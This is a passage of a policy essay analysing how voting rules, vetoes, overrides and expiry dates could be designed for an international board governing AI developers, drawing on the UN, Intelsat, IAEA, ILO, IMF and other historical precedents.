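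Companies can also advise governments. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI safety board whose members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. In January 2025 the next administration issued a memo ending all memberships on the department's advisory committees. A developer is unlikely to give up much power for a role that the government can end so easily.

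### Three seats out of nine

If companies did get votes, their influence would depend on how many votes a decision required. Suppose three rival developers each hold one seat on a nine-seat board, governments and public representatives hold the other six, and all six outside members support a measure that the developers oppose. The measure would pass under a simple majority rule, but the developers could block it together if it needed seven votes.

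| Rule | All three developers vote no | One developer breaks ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes needed | 6 to 3, fails | 7 to 2, passes |
| Six votes needed | 6 to 3, passes | 7 to 2, passes |
| Five votes needed, but each developer has a veto | 6 to 3, fails | 7 to 2, fails |

Under the seven-vote rule, the developers can block a measure only if they all vote against it. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of siding with the outsiders, the measure would pass about 49 percent of the time. Under the six-vote rule, the developers cannot block a measure on their own, but they can if one outside member joins them. A company with a lot of money and an interest in who gets appointed might be able to win over that member.

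Developers are most likely to vote differently from one another when a measure restricts only one of them. An order delaying one company's new model would help its two rivals, whereas an order delaying everyone's would give all three a reason to vote no. A seven-vote rule would therefore work better for disciplining a single reckless company than for slowing the whole industry, while individual vetoes would let any one company block either kind of order.

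The seven-vote rule gives any three outside members the same blocking power, so which side benefits depends on what happens when a vote fails. Three outsiders can stop a release if a developer needs seven votes to release a model, but three developers can ensure it goes ahead if the board needs seven votes to halt it. Outsiders could therefore accept generous voting rights for developers on a board that must approve every release, but should be wary of them on a board that must vote to stop one.

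### Limits on special standing

Special voting rights can expire on a fixed date. The European Union's Treaty of Nice gave Poland nearly as many votes in the Council as Germany, which had twice as many people. Poland agreed in the Treaty of Lisbon to give these up after a long delay. From November 2014 most decisions needed 55 percent of the member countries, representing 65 percent of the population. Any government could still ask for the old count until March 2017, when the old rule lapsed without another vote.

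The United States accepted temporary terms at Intelsat because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. It traded later influence for control early on, when the most important technical choices were still open. Forethought notes that the United States might refuse such a trade over AI if it expected its lead to grow.

Forethought's AGI plan would replace its interim terms within five years of reaching AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defends waiting because advanced AI could help people design a better system, but it also warns that the first AGI project could quickly become a de facto world government. The renegotiation could then come too late, so an earlier date would be safer, such as when AI can do most AI research.

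A veto can also be limited to named subjects, as the golden share in US Steel is, but it can be hard to decide which matters fall under those subjects. The Security Council's veto does not apply to procedural matters, but the great powers declared in 1945 that they could also veto the decision on whether a matter was procedural. The Soviet Union soon began using its veto to keep new members out. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think these early habits may have mattered more than the wording of the Charter. In an AI body, a court or an independent panel should decide which matters a veto covers, and no developer should vote on its own case. The UN Charter has a weak version of the second rule. A country must abstain when the Council recommends how to settle a dispute it is party to, but it may vote on sanctions or force against itself.

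Override votes turn a veto into a delay. Intelsat lowered its voting threshold after 60 days, and all but three governors, voting together, could outvote the rest whatever their voting share. The UN has no rule as strong, but its General Assembly now meets after each veto to hear the vetoing country's explanation. Stimson Center's *UN Charter Day Discussion* describes this as making a veto more damaging to the country's reputation. On the nine-seat board, six votes might override a developer's veto after 90 days. The disputed release or training run would have to stop during that time, because a developer could do a great deal before the override.

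Tying seats to current capability can change little in practice, even if it sounds fairer than naming permanent holders. The IAEA's board reviews its "most advanced" members every year, yet Mayhew reports that an American delegate admitted in 1969 that the board had "11 de facto permanent members". Some seats have moved. Brazil had Latin America's designated seat in 1957, and Argentina had it in 1963. In 1977 the board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, but because of apartheid rather than any Egyptian lead in nuclear technology. The board would find it harder to depart from a published test of capability.

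Tying the number of votes to capability would be riskier. A developer that pulled ahead would gain votes on the board just when the board most needed to restrain it. Population is also a poor basis because, as Forethought points out, a country could multiply its votes by creating digital citizens. Forethought prefers fixed weights, but accepts that these could become badly disproportionate. One option is to give each developer a single seat once it passes the capability test, and to increase its inspection duties rather than its votes as its systems improve.

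### Removing a veto against its holder's wishes

A party with a veto over amendments can use it to protect its other privileges. The UN's smaller members accepted the great powers' veto in 1945 partly in return for a promised conference to review the Charter. Foreign Policy In Focus calls this the "San Francisco promise" and says it has not been kept. The Article 109 Coalition, a group of organisations, formally launched in 2025 to push for the conference, according to the Stimson Center (2026). Even if the coalition succeeds, all five permanent members must approve any change to the Charter, as Daley Planet points out.

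The ILO has the same problem in a milder form. Ten of the government seats on its Governing Body belong permanently to states "of chief industrial importance". An amendment adopted in 1986 would abolish these seats, but it needs ratification by at least five of the ten states that hold them and was still not in force nearly forty years later. Deadlock can also occur without vetoes. No state can veto changes to the IAEA's statute, but a 1999 amendment to enlarge its board had still not taken effect in 2026 because too few members had accepted it.

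Veto holders sometimes accept a smaller share of the seats or votes if they keep their veto. In 1963 the UN General Assembly voted to add four elected seats to the Security Council. China was the only permanent member to vote in favour, but all five had ratified the change by 1965. At the International Monetary Fund, changing the voting shares takes 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has about 16 percent, which is enough to block a change. In 2010 the members agreed to give China and other growing economies more votes. The US Congress held up the change until the end of 2015 and then approved it, and the United States kept its veto.

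A stronger power can also force a holder to give up the veto itself. Britain's House of Lords could reject any bill until 1911, when it voted to reduce this power to a delay of about two years. It did so only because the king had agreed to appoint hundreds of new lords who would have outvoted the existing ones. An AI controller would need to face a similar threat before it gave up a veto, for example from a legislature that could close its data centres.

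Members could also leave the old body and found another. Democracy Without Borders supports a second UN Charter and compares reluctant powers to the American states that hesitated to ratify the US Constitution. The earlier Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to approve any amendment, but the Constitution took effect once nine had ratified it. Rhode Island, a small state that needed its neighbours' trade, held out until 1790 and then joined, partly because it faced tariffs as a foreign country. A new AI body formed without the United States, or without the leading developer, would have no authority over the systems it most needed to govern.

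An expiry date in the founding agreement avoids much of this difficulty, because the holder would need the others' votes to keep its veto. The holder could still ignore the expiry unless someone could make it comply. Forethought therefore proposes putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States, giving every founder's leaders access to switches that shut down the data centres, and splitting the encrypted models among the founders so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock one. These measures would give the other founders something to withhold when the interim terms ended. But the other half of the computing power would be in the United States, where the government could send engineers to remove the switches.
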